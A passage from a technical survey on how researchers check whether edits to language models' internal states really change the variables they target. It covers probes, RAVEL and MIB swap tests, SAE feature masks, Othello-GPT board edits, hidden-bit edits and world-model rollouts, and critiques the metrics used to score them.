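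The probe and the language model may extrapolate differently to edited states, since neither was trained on them and the two networks may respond to different parts of the state. If the state holds duplicate copies of grammatical number, the guiding probe and the validation probe may both read a copy that later layers don't use. Editing that copy would give high completeness without changing the output. If an edit changed only the copy that later layers use, the output would change but completeness would be low.

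Canby and colleagues offer some evidence that their measure is relevant to the model's predictions. Unedited BERT chose the right verb form in 98.6% of the test sentences. When they passed the edited final-layer states to the part of the model that predicts words, more complete edits generally reduced this accuracy more. However, the gradient edits reduced accuracy most at settings beyond their most reliable ones, where completeness was already near its maximum and selectivity was falling. Choosing the strength that changes the model's answers most would therefore produce unnecessary side effects. Canby and colleagues recommend using validation probes to choose the setting instead.

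There is also a risk that a probe trained on the subject's number learns to detect the form of the upcoming verb instead when it is applied to the final layer. The state at the blank is used directly to predict the verb, so it must contain information about the verb's form, and in a correct sentence the verb always has the same number as the subject. Making the subject independent of the nearby noun doesn't prevent this confusion, and an edit could get a high completeness score by changing only the choice of verb.

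### A test with an 8-billion-parameter model

An edit that works directly on the choice of verb does score well. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) introduced such an edit, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. HDMI needs no probe. To change a subject from singular to plural, it moves the state to raise the model's score for "are" and lower its score for "is". They applied the same measures to the final layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

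At the final layer, the score of each word is a weighted sum of the state's entries plus a constant. If w_are and w_is are the weights for the two words, the gradient of the difference in scores is w_are − w_is at every state. Khorasani and colleagues take 30 steps of size 1, so the edit is

ĥ = h + 30(w_are − w_is)

For a given pair of verbs, this edit adds a fixed vector, much as activation steering does. Lowering the old word's score matters because the weights of two related words can overlap, so raising the score of "are" alone may also raise the score of "is". Without this step in Llama, completeness on the Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while selectivity stayed at 0.81.

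On those sentences, they report the following scores:

| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
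| Pythia-70M | FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-70M | PGD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

(For PGD in Pythia-70M, their appendix instead repeats the Llama scores, which looks like a copying error.)

Khorasani and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that HDMI reliably changes the encoded property. But HDMI is built only from the weights for the two verbs, so one would also expect high completeness if the validation probe were detecting the verb form. A probe at the subject's position in an earlier layer would be a better test, because the state there doesn't yet encode a choice of verb.

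In Llama, as in BERT's last layers, AlterRep was much more reliable than the gradient edits, contrary to the results for GPT-2 and the larger Pythia models. The Llama result is weak evidence against the published conclusion, because Khorasani and colleagues tried only three values of ε (0.5, 1 and 10). The best value for BERT had been 0.112, less than a quarter of the smallest value they tried. The scale of states differs between models, so 0.5 may not be too strong for Llama, but such a coarse search could easily miss the best setting. In some Pythia-70M tasks, the probes that guided the edits were also only about 70% accurate at first, so Khorasani and colleagues gave them more training data.

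They also used CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that each test one grammatical phenomenon. In one task, "John walked because" should lead to "he" and "Jane walked because" to "she". The edit should change the gender and preserve a protected variable, the type of the most recent preposition. This variable is a problem because the example contains no preposition from their list. In the gender task and three others, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1.00 in both models, most likely because the type of preposition never varied in those sentences. The probe would then always give the same answer, and no edit could lower the score.

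The reliability score can make a failed edit look moderately successful. On the gender task in Pythia-70M, AlterRep had a completeness of 0.50 and a selectivity of 1.00, giving a reliability of 0.67. Half of the examples called for a change to "she" and half for a change to "he". An edit that made every state read as female, whatever the intended value, would get the same scores.

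## How can one check the effect on the model's answers?

One can run the rest of the network from the edited state and look at the model's answers, a step that validation probes don't require. If an edit changes the country that the model encodes for Paris from France to Japan, the model should answer "Japan" to a question about the country and still answer "French" to a question about the language.

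Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark on this idea. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

### One swap and two questions

A typical test uses the source sentence "Tokyo is a large city", which doesn't ask about any attribute. The researcher takes the part of the state for "Tokyo" that should hold the country, copies it into the state at the last token of "Paris", and lets the model complete two prompts. One asks for the country of Paris and the other for its language. Over many such swaps, the scores are:

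- Cause: how often the model gives the source's value when the prompt asks about the edited attribute.
- Isolation: how often the model keeps the original value when the prompt asks about a different attribute, averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle: the average of Cause and Isolation.

| Edit | Country of Paris | Language of Paris | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
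| Perfect edit of the country | Japan | French | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap of the whole state | Japan | Japanese | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| No edit | France | French | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Real scores differ a little from these. Some cities share a continent or a language, so the model sometimes gives the source's value even when the edit does nothing.

Either score is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. When Huang and colleagues tried to edit the language of cities in Llama2-7B by swapping SAE features, Isolation was 91.8%, but Cause was only 5.0%, so the edit hardly did anything. Editing the country with DAS gave a Cause of 83.8% but an Isolation of 30.1%. Copying more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Isolation.

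Failed edits can also get a middling Disentangle score, because the score is an ordinary average. The SAE edit of the language scores 48%, but it would score 9% under the harmonic mean, which Canby and colleagues used for reliability.

### How the methods ranked

Huang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing what to swap in Llama2-7B, at layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entities. They tested each method on entities that it had not seen in training, and separately on familiar entities in new prompts. The Disentangle scores, averaged over the five kinds of entity, were:

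| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | Everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | Main directions of variation, selected with a classifier | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | SAE features, selected with a classifier | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| RLAP | The directions that RLACE would remove | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DBM | Single entries, selected by a learned mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
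| Multi-task DBM | The same, but also trained for Isolation | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | A learned subspace | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, but also trained for Isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Making no edit would score about 50%. On new entities, only the four methods that train on the model's answers scored higher. The whole-state swap scored lower, presumably because changing one token often disturbs the answer without producing the source's value.

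Ordinary DAS trains only on cases where the answer should change, while the multi-task version also trains on cases where it should stay the same. For edits to the country, this raised Isolation from 30.1% to 82.7% but lowered Cause from 83.8% to 65.6%. On new verbs, multi-task DAS had an average Isolation of 90.2% and a Cause of 8.8%, which is close to the result of making no edit. Every verb has its own past tense and pronunciation, so a subspace that works for some verbs may not work for others.

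Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods, especially country from language and latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues treat this as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge, because a perfect score may be impossible if the model doesn't store two attributes separately.

Another problem is that Isolation requires a city's continent to stay the same when its country is changed, even though the country determines the continent. After an edit with a perfect score, the model would place Paris in both Japan and Europe. If the network computes the continent from the country, a faithful edit should change both answers, and RAVEL would count the change of continent as an error. No ordinary city is in both Japan and Europe, so a perfect RAVEL score may also require an off-distribution state.

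Sun and colleagues report that HyperDAS, which chooses the tokens as well as the subspace, did better in Llama3-8B than multi-task DAS, which had an average Disentangle score of 76.0%. HyperDAS averaged 84.7% with a separate hypernetwork for each kind of entity and 80.7% with one for all of them. For cities, Cause rose from 55.8% to 70.8% and Isolation from 77.9% to 93.9%. Some of the gain may come from editing more of the text, since HyperDAS selected several tokens 53% of the time and multi-task DAS always edited one. A variant that had to treat the base and source texts alike, also with one hypernetwork for all kinds of entity, had a Cause of only 2 to 22%, but its average Disentangle score was still 54.8% because it rarely changed anything.

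### Swapping SAE features

The methods above mostly look for a subspace that fits a given attribute. An SAE instead learns its features without labels, and the researcher then looks for the ones that carry the attribute. In its basic form, it computes a list of features f from the state h and rebuilds the state as r:

f = ReLU(W_E h + b_E)

r = W_D f + b_D

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_D is the direction of one feature, so r is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training makes r similar to h but penalises large values in f, so only a small share of the features are active for any one state. Researchers typically aim for 20 to 200 active features out of thousands.

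To edit the country, one can swap the values of some features and leave the others alone. Suppose the state for "Paris" has a "France" feature at 5 and a "French language" feature at 3, while the state for "Tokyo" has a "Japan" feature at 4. The edit should set "France" to 0 and "Japan" to 4, and keep "French language" at 3. Real features seldom come with such clear labels, so a learned mask selects them. The mask gives each feature a number m between 0 and 1, and the new value of the feature is

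(1 − m) × value for Paris + m × value for Tokyo

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) trains such masks on 7,000 examples. The answer should change in half of the examples and stay the same in the rest. Training gradually pushes each m towards 0 or 1. The SAE then turns the new feature values back into a state.

That state also lacks whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, h − r, which one can add back from the base state. Mueller and colleagues did this in MIB, but Karvonen and colleagues left it out because adding it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 2 percentage points. The score may have dropped because the missing part still contained some of the old value.

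SAEBench covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On RAVEL, Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual numbers of active features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs learn broad and narrow features at the same time, while ordinary SAEs often merge them. For example, since every Indian city is in Asia, an SAE can represent Mumbai's location with one active feature instead of two by learning "India" and "Asia except India" rather than "India" and "Asia". Swapping the Asia feature would then have no effect on Mumbai, while swapping the India feature would change both its country and its continent. Matryoshka SAEs also merged features the least, which may explain part of their advantage.

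A supervised method that learned a rotation along with the mask scored 87% on the same test. RAVEL scores tended to be higher for SAEs with more than 400 active features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that having few active features forces several concepts into one feature. But SAEs with fewer active features are often easier for people to interpret, so the best SAE for editing may be harder to interpret.

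### The same comparison on more tasks

The part of MIB that tests causal variables measures IIA on tasks that include RAVEL's cities, two-digit addition, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. For RAVEL, this is similar to the Disentangle score because half of the base prompts ask about the edited attribute. Mueller and colleagues leave out prompts that the model gets wrong, which has a large effect on RAVEL, where Llama-3.1-8B was right only 66.5% of the time.

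Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, later added a useful baseline, a random subspace with as many dimensions as the one DAS learns. The table gives IIA in Llama-3.1-8B as an average over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. All the scores are percentages:

| Variable | Random subspace | Whole state | Masked SAE features | Masked entries | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
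| Position of the answer, colour questions | 33 (33) | 46 (68) | 58 (65) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 33 (33) | 47 (72) | 55 (67) | 69 (82) | 74 (84) |
| Carry in addition | 26 (26) | 35 (45) | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |
| Continent of a city | 62 (62) | 53 (62) | 64 (72) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) |
| Country of a city | 51 (51) | 47 (53) | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
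| Language of a city | 56 (57) | 47 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |

DAS did best on every variable here. Masks over SAE features did worse than masks over the plain entries of the state, even though a single entry need not mean anything. This is evidence against using these SAEs, which were public ones trained by other researchers, to edit known variables. Other SAEs might do better, since SAEBench found large differences between designs.

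The random baseline makes the RAVEL results look weaker. A random subspace probably changes few answers, so it is right whenever the answer should stay the same or the two cities share a value. A score of 62% for the continent would mean that about a quarter of the pairs share a continent. Whole-state patching was worse than this baseline on average for all three attributes. Even DAS reached only 64% for the country. If DAS never disturbed the other attributes, it changed the country in only 28% of the cases in which it should have.

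The choice of test pairs can also make an edit look better than it is. In one set of addition problems, the source differed from the base only in whether there was a carry, and DAS seemed to find a subspace for the carry in Llama's middle layers. But in these pairs the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, so the subspace could have held that digit instead. With randomly chosen pairs, the same kind of swap failed completely.

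### Taking the expected answer from the model

All of these tests need an expected answer for every swap, which usually comes from a list of facts or a program. Muratore and Mathis's method only requires the researcher to list the possible answers and give a rule for how a swap should change the model's choice among them. The remaining information comes from the model's own probabilities.

Suppose a question has four options labelled X, C, P and A, and the model gives "C" a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. Dividing by their total of 0.85 gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), the relative probability of each position. If the fourth option is the most probable in the source question, copying the position should make "A" the most probable here. The method learns a subspace for which the probabilities after a swap match those from the source, and it doesn't require knowing which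 option is correct.

The choice between the model's own answers and the correct answers matters when the model is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B on 2,241 science questions, of which the model answered 79.7% correctly. They then tested 111 pairs in which the model got the source question wrong. A faithful copy should transfer the wrong answer. Subspaces trained on the model's own probabilities did so in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 72.1% for those trained on the correct answers. On MIB's official score, which rewards correct answers, the subspaces trained on correct answers did better, with 71.5% against 70.0%. Training an edit towards correct answers can therefore raise its score while making it a worse copy of what the model encodes.

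On colour questions, the method did about as well as DAS with the same training budget. On RAVEL, it did worse than DAS for all three attributes in both models. The RAVEL targets were poor because the model often spread its probability over many countries, continents and languages, and its top choice for the continent was right in only 43.8% of prompts.

Another comparison used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave the ball to", which should continue with "Ann". The variable was the position of the repeated name, and the edits changed the output of three attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The targets for this task came from MIB's formula instead of the model's probabilities. IIA was 80.1% for the new method, 79.0% for DAS, 77.2% for a swap of the heads' whole output, 40.5% for a random subspace and 33.3% for no edit. The first three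 scores are too close to show much about which method is best. For a second variable, the identity of the repeated name, making no edit scored 100%, because changing that variable should not change the answer. Accuracy is useless for such a variable, so MIB compares the sizes of the effects on the two names' scores instead.

The measured effect also depends on how one reads the answer. After swaps of the carry at layer 19, the model preferred the right one of the two possible sums 71.3% of the time. When it could write any number, it wrote the right one only 46.3% of the time. The edits often changed which of the two sums the model preferred, but the model then wrote a different number altogether.

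A researcher can also request a value without a source input, because the list of answers is fixed. A small linear map turns the difference between the requested and current probabilities into an edit within the learned subspace. In Gemma-2-2B, edits to the answer's position produced the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases. Edits to the carry did so in only 63.7%, where chance is 50%.

### Comparing an edit with a rewritten text

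One can also change the variable in the text itself and see what the model does, instead of specifying the right answer. For CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews that Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues published in 2022, people rewrote each review to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the service, and leave the rest alone. The difference between a sentiment model's outputs on the two versions is the effect that a method should predict.

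For example, suppose that changing a review's text from praise for the food to a complaint lowers the model's probability of a positive rating from 0.9 to 0.4. An edit to the model's representation of the original review that lowers the probability to 0.6 has an effect that is too small by 0.2. An edit that lowers it to 0.1 has an effect that is too large by 0.3. A test that only checked whether the rating changed from positive to negative would reject the first edit and accept the second, although the first is closer to the true effect.

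This check works only for variables that people can change separately in writing. A writer can change a review's description of the food from good to bad, but no ordinary city in Japan otherwise resembles Paris. A rewritten review may also differ from the original in tone or length, and those differences would contribute to the measured effect.

### When answers and probes disagree

An edit can change the model's answer without fully changing the variable. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few important features can alter behaviour even when many features carry the concept. Such an edit would pass RAVEL's test, but a validation probe might still detect much of the old value. For this reason, SAEBench also includes tests that set selected features to zero and then measure how well probes can still detect the concept.

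An edit can also change the answer by writing the new answer directly. At layer 29 of Llama3-8B, HyperDAS often placed its edits on punctuation in structured prompts, where nobody had previously found attributes of cities. By that layer, the model may already be computing its answer. The Cause score could then be high even though a probe at the city's name would correctly show that the country represented there had not changed.

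Sometimes the probe detects a change but the answer stays the same. The edit may have missed a second copy of the variable, as in Tucker and colleagues' experiments with BERT, or the network may not use what the probe reads. RAVEL contains a possible example. A linear probe at layer 7 of Llama2-7B correctly classified the continent of 96% of new cities. But at layer 16, swapping the directions that RLACE finds for the continent changed the answer to the source's continent only 21.0% of the time. This is only suggestive because the layers differ, but DAS changed the answer 86.4% of the time at layer 16, so the answer could be changed there.

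Probes can also fail where swaps succeed. Huang and colleagues' probe gave the right latitude for only 18% of new cities, yet swapping a DAS subspace transferred the latitude 63.2% of the time. A probe must learn a separate output for each of more than a hundred latitudes, while a swap can copy a value the researcher has no label for. The latitude probe was right for every city it had seen in training. The past-tense probe was also right for every familiar verb, but it got every new verb wrong. Such probes have probably memorised individual words, so researchers should test a validation probe for an attribute with many values on new entities before using it to judge an edit.

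## Does the network go on to compute with the new value?

An edit can change a network's answer by making a different output more likely, without changing the variable the network uses to compute the answer. A stricter test is whether the network uses the edited value in the next step of its computation. Suppose a network keeps a running total of 7, and an edit changes it to 9. If the next instruction is to double the total, the output should be 18, and if the next instruction is to subtract one, it should be 8. An edit that only made "18" more likely would pass when the instruction is to double and fail when it is to subtract. To pass in both cases, the network has to apply its usual rule to the edited value.

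The researcher needs to know the rule to predict the right output, so most of the evidence comes from games and other artificial tasks.

### Changing one square of a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in the board game Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time.

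A move in Othello is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same player. Suppose it is Black's turn, and a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, that line no longer makes the move legal, and the new black disc may make other moves legal. The correct prediction therefore depends on the edited square and on many unedited ones.

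Li and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe that read the colour of each square with about 98% accuracy in its best layer. They used the probe's gradient to change one square in the state at the latest move. They repeated the edit at every layer from 4 onwards, because later layers also draw on earlier positions, which still encode the old board. In one example, the next layer undid an edit made at layer 5.

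To score an edit, they took the model's top N moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves in this list plus the legal moves missing from it. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored the unedited predictions against the edited board. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means at least 94% of the lists had no errors. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The model can't have memorised the legal moves for those boards, so it must have worked them out.

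Li and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the board nonlinearly, because linear probes for black, white and empty squares did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had been looking for the wrong variable. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate. To edit a square, they simply added the probe's direction for the new value at each layer. This worked at least as well as the gradient edit:

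| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors with the nonlinear edit | Errors with the linear edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The model probably predicts legal moves by using its board alongside some simpler method. The usual account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, is that the model first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. This seems incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Their edits still worked at that stage of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, which suggests that the model was still using the board.

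The experiments cover only one step after the edit, so they don't test whether the model would update the edited board correctly after another move. The edits also continued up to the last layers, where they could affect the output more directly.

### Flipping a hidden bit

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) edited a state only once and then checked the next step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write the state after each one.

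There are eight possible states. Each has a visible part with four values, which the model can find by counting the moves in any order, and a hidden bit, which depends on their order. One version of the task follows the multiplication of quaternions, an extension of the complex numbers. Its states are 1, i, j, k and their negatives. The letter (or 1) is the visible part and the sign plays the role of the hidden bit, although the model reads and writes arbitrary letters instead. A move multiplies the state from the left by i, j or one of their inverses. The products needed here are:

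i × j = k, j × i = −k, i × k = −j, j × k = i

Starting from 1, the moves j and then i lead to i × j = k. The opposite order leads to j × i = −k, which has the same visible part but a different sign.

Now suppose that the model has just written k, and an edit changes the encoded state to −k. The next state should be as follows:

| Next move | From the original state, k | From the edited state, −k |
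|---|---|---|
| i | −j | j |
| j | i | −i |

The text still says k, so a model that goes by the text alone will give the answers in the middle column.

To make the edit, Shih and colleagues averaged the model's states at layer 12 for each of the eight values, at the token that gives the hidden bit. They then used

ĥ = h + PPᵀ(μ_new − μ_old)

where μ_old and μ_new are the averages for two values that differ only in the hidden bit, and the columns of P are 16 directions in a space of 3,584. This is the mean shift, restricted to a small subspace. They gave the model a correct record of the states up to that point and looked at the hidden bit it predicted for the next one.

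The prediction agreed with the edited state in 80% of cases in the quaternion task, and in 91% in a second version based on the symmetries of a square. When the edits used 16 random directions, or 16 directions perpendicular to the chosen ones, agreement was only about 2%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model nearly always continued from the original state after these edits. Fewer than 16 of the chosen directions were needed, since one gave the full effect in the quaternion task and two in the square task.

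The same edit had no effect beyond chance in the original Qwen model, or in a version that Shih and colleagues trained on the final answers alone. A probe could read the current hidden bit perfectly in all three models, because the bit is just the token at that position. In the quaternion task, a probe for the next hidden bit was 97% accurate in the model trained on the written states, but at most 54% accurate in the other two. Those two models had probably never learned the rule, so they could not apply it to the edited value.

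### Could the edit have supplied the answer?

Agreement of 80% or 91% would be weaker evidence that the network computes with the new value if the edit simply pushed the model towards a particular bit. Shih and colleagues checked this by comparing moves that should lead from the same edited state to different bits. From −k, for example, the move i leads to a positive state and j to a negative one, so an edit that always favoured "positive" would be right for i and wrong for j. The predictions matched the actual move more often than the alternative by 57 percentage points in the quaternion task and 68 in the square task.

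Another worry is that a state copied from a different run might already contain that run's next state, because the prompt starts with the full list of moves. To test this, Shih and colleagues copied states from runs whose next move led to the opposite bit to the current run's. In the example, they would take −k from a run where the next move was j, giving −i, and insert it into a run where the next move was i. Applying i to −k gives j, which is positive, while repeating the copied run's answer gives a negative sign. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in the quaternion task and 90% in the square task.

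They repeated these tests with Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. Agreement with the edited state was 93% and 94%, and the gaps on the two controls were between 84 and 89 percentage points.

None of these tests rules out the possibility that the edit inverted the model's next prediction instead of changing the stored state. In both tasks, reversing the sign of the state always reverses the sign of the next state, whatever the move, so either kind of edit would produce the same results. Testing a variable with a less symmetrical rule, such as a total that the model may have to double, would distinguish the two explanations.

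The path of the edit's effect is consistent with a stored state but doesn't prove one. In the quaternion task, Shih and colleagues removed 94% of the preference for the edited state by blocking a single attention link at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit. In the square task, no single link accounted for more than 24%, and a set of four accounted for 69%. The prediction evidently draws on the edited token, but an inverting signal could travel along the same links.

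### Letting the model continue

In those tests, the model received a correct record up to the edit. Shih and colleagues also let Qwen write the whole record itself and kept only the runs that were correct up to the edited token, which were 46% of runs in the quaternion task and 77% in the square task. Agreement at the next step was 66% in the quaternion task and 90% in the square task, so only the square task passed the 70% threshold they had set in advance.

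After the edit, the model ran to the end of the task. In the square task, it remained consistent with the edit in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states and in 85% of final answers. In the quaternion task, the figures were roughly 70 to 73% for the states and 72% for the final answers.

The later steps may no longer depend on the internal edit, because once the model has written a next state with the changed bit, it can read that bit from its own text. They do show that the model doesn't correct the contradiction by returning to the original path.

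### Twelve steps of simulated physics

A network that produces no text has to carry the edit forward in its internal state. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied one such network, a world model, which predicts how an environment will develop. The environment is a square arena in which two discs move and collide. The network's state consists of 192 numbers, which it updates at every time step.

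The edit changes one component of one disc's velocity. The network must then predict the next 12 steps without any further observations or edits. Since a simulator generates the motion, Liu and Chen could calculate exactly what should happen after the change.

They built the edit in three stages:

1. For 1,024 training cases, they showed the network the scene with and without the velocity change, and recorded the difference between the two states.
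2. They found the few directions that best capture these differences.
3. They fitted a linear map that takes the discs' positions and velocities and the requested change, and predicts how far to move along each direction.

A new edit doesn't require the state the network would have had after seeing the changed scene. Four was the smallest number of directions tested that worked in at least two of the three networks.

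A prediction counted as correct only if it met five criteria. These covered:

- the edited velocity immediately after the edit;
- quantities that follow from it, such as the discs' relative velocity;
- all positions and velocities over the next 12 steps;
- the seven positions and velocities that should not have changed at the moment of the edit;
- physical consistency, for example that the discs don't overlap.

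The criteria for the edited and the unchanged velocities resemble completeness and selectivity, while the 12-step criterion tests later use. A network passed if at least 80% of its predictions were correct, both in scenes without contact and in scenes where the unedited path included contact and the edit altered what followed. Liu and Chen fixed the method and then applied it to three newly trained networks:

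| Network | Correct without contact | Correct with contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three networks passed, which met the standard set in advance. When the networks saw the changed velocity as an ordinary observation, at least 92% of their predictions were correct in every test, and the edit usually came close to that accuracy. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks, and edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time didn't reproduce the effect.

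These controls matter because the tolerances were loose. The requested changes in velocity were 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, and an error of up to about 0.14 in the edited velocity was always acceptable. An edit that had no effect would therefore meet the criterion for the edited velocity for the two smaller changes.

Liu and Chen tried to edit a disc's position by shifting it 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The predictions met the criteria in all three development networks, but they also did so after a random edit and after no edit at all. The shifts may have been too small for the criteria to detect. If the tolerance for velocities also applied to positions, relative to their usual spread, a disc could be more than 0.2 out of place and still count as correct. Liu and Chen rightly treat this result as showing nothing about position.

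The edit also worked for changes it was not fitted to. Liu and Chen used it to change both velocity components of one disc, with directions and a map fitted only to changes in a single component. In networks that had trained on changes to one component, typically 90% of the predictions were correct, compared with 97% when the networks observed the change to both components directly.

The edit changes the state along only four directions, but its effect spreads to the other dimensions. According to linear approximations of the network's update, less than 3% of the effect, measured by its squared size, remained in those four directions after one step. The network therefore doesn't store velocity separately in four dimensions, and an edit can be small and precise even though the later computation involves much of the state. Training may have helped these networks continue from the edited velocity,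 since half of their training examples contained a sudden change in velocity.

### When there is no known rule

The sentiment of a review or the gender of a pronoun has no rule like i × k = −j. Researchers can sometimes check several consequences of an edit instead, such as whether changing a city's country also changes the continent the model gives for it. But that test is fair only if the model computes the continent from the country, and researchers usually don't know whether it does.

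Even when the rule is clear, there is nothing to edit if the network never stores the value. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined texts in which objects go into and out of boxes, followed by a question about what a box contains. The models did not update the boxes' contents as they read, but seemed to gather the relevant facts once the question was clear. If so, there is no running state to edit before the question, and a failed edit gives no evidence about whether the model understands the changes.

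Results differ on other tasks. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters to count identical items, where each new item should add one. A linear probe could read the count at the final token, but moving the state along the probe's direction there almost never changed the answer. Shifting the states at all the item positions changed it in three of the models. When Dai and Fan replaced the states of the last few items with those from another sequence, the model carried that sequence's count forward, and the same kind of swap changed the result in an object-tracking task. These models seem to carry a running value, but it is spread over several positions, so an edit at a single token can fail even when the network stores the variable.

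Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, avoid having to name the variable. They take a state and let the model continue with many different operations, such as comparing, inverting or combining what it has read. Two states are equivalent if the model's output probabilities are similar after every operation. The distance between states h and h′ is

distance = average over operations k of JS(pₖ(h), pₖ(h′))

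where pₖ(h) is the set of output probabilities after operation k, and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Two states that give the same answer now can still be far apart if they lead to different answers later.

Ma and colleagues used this distance to test whether a model has one compact code that all the operations share or a separate code for each. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, a shared code described the responses more compactly at about the same accuracy. They also tried the method on 16 small transformers whose structure they knew. It classified 14 correctly, but it found a shared code in one of the 12 that had none.

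A researcher could use the same distance to check an edit, by comparing the edited state with a natural state that has the intended value. The researcher would not need to know the right answer after each operation, but would still have to choose the operations. Two states that match on all the chosen operations could still differ on one that was not tested.

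## Can an edit give the right answer by the wrong route?

An edit can change a network's answer because later layers use the new value in the usual way. It can also change the answer by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but pushes the output in the same direction. Both cases count equally towards IIA because the answer is the same. In the second case, a successful edit is weak evidence of how the network normally computes its answer.

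Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that subspace swaps can also give the right answer by the wrong route, even though everything in the edited state comes from a real run.

### A swap that activates an unused direction

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the variable, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but later layers use it, and a positive value would change the answer. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

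Suppose the base state is (−1, 0), the source state is (1, 0), and the edit replaces the base's component along v = (1, 1)/√2 with the source's. The source's component is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the difference is √2. The edit therefore adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the base state, which gives (0, 1).

| What is copied from the source | Edited state | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
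| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction v | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the last swap affects the output. It works because v combines a direction along which the two runs differ with one that can change the answer, although neither direction has both properties. If v makes an angle α with the first axis, the second coordinate changes by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. DAS searches for directions that change the output, so it can easily find one like v.

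The edited state (0, 1) is not longer than the natural states, so checking its length would not reveal the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a subspace swap never moves a state further than copying the whole source state would.

Comparing the swap with whole-state patching reveals the wrong route in this example, but not in every case. Makelov and colleagues also describe a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third unit carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both swaps give the source's value for every pair of inputs, as does copying the whole state, so comparing outputs doesn't reveal that the swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2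 relies on the second unit, which plays no part in the ordinary computation.

### Name order in GPT-2

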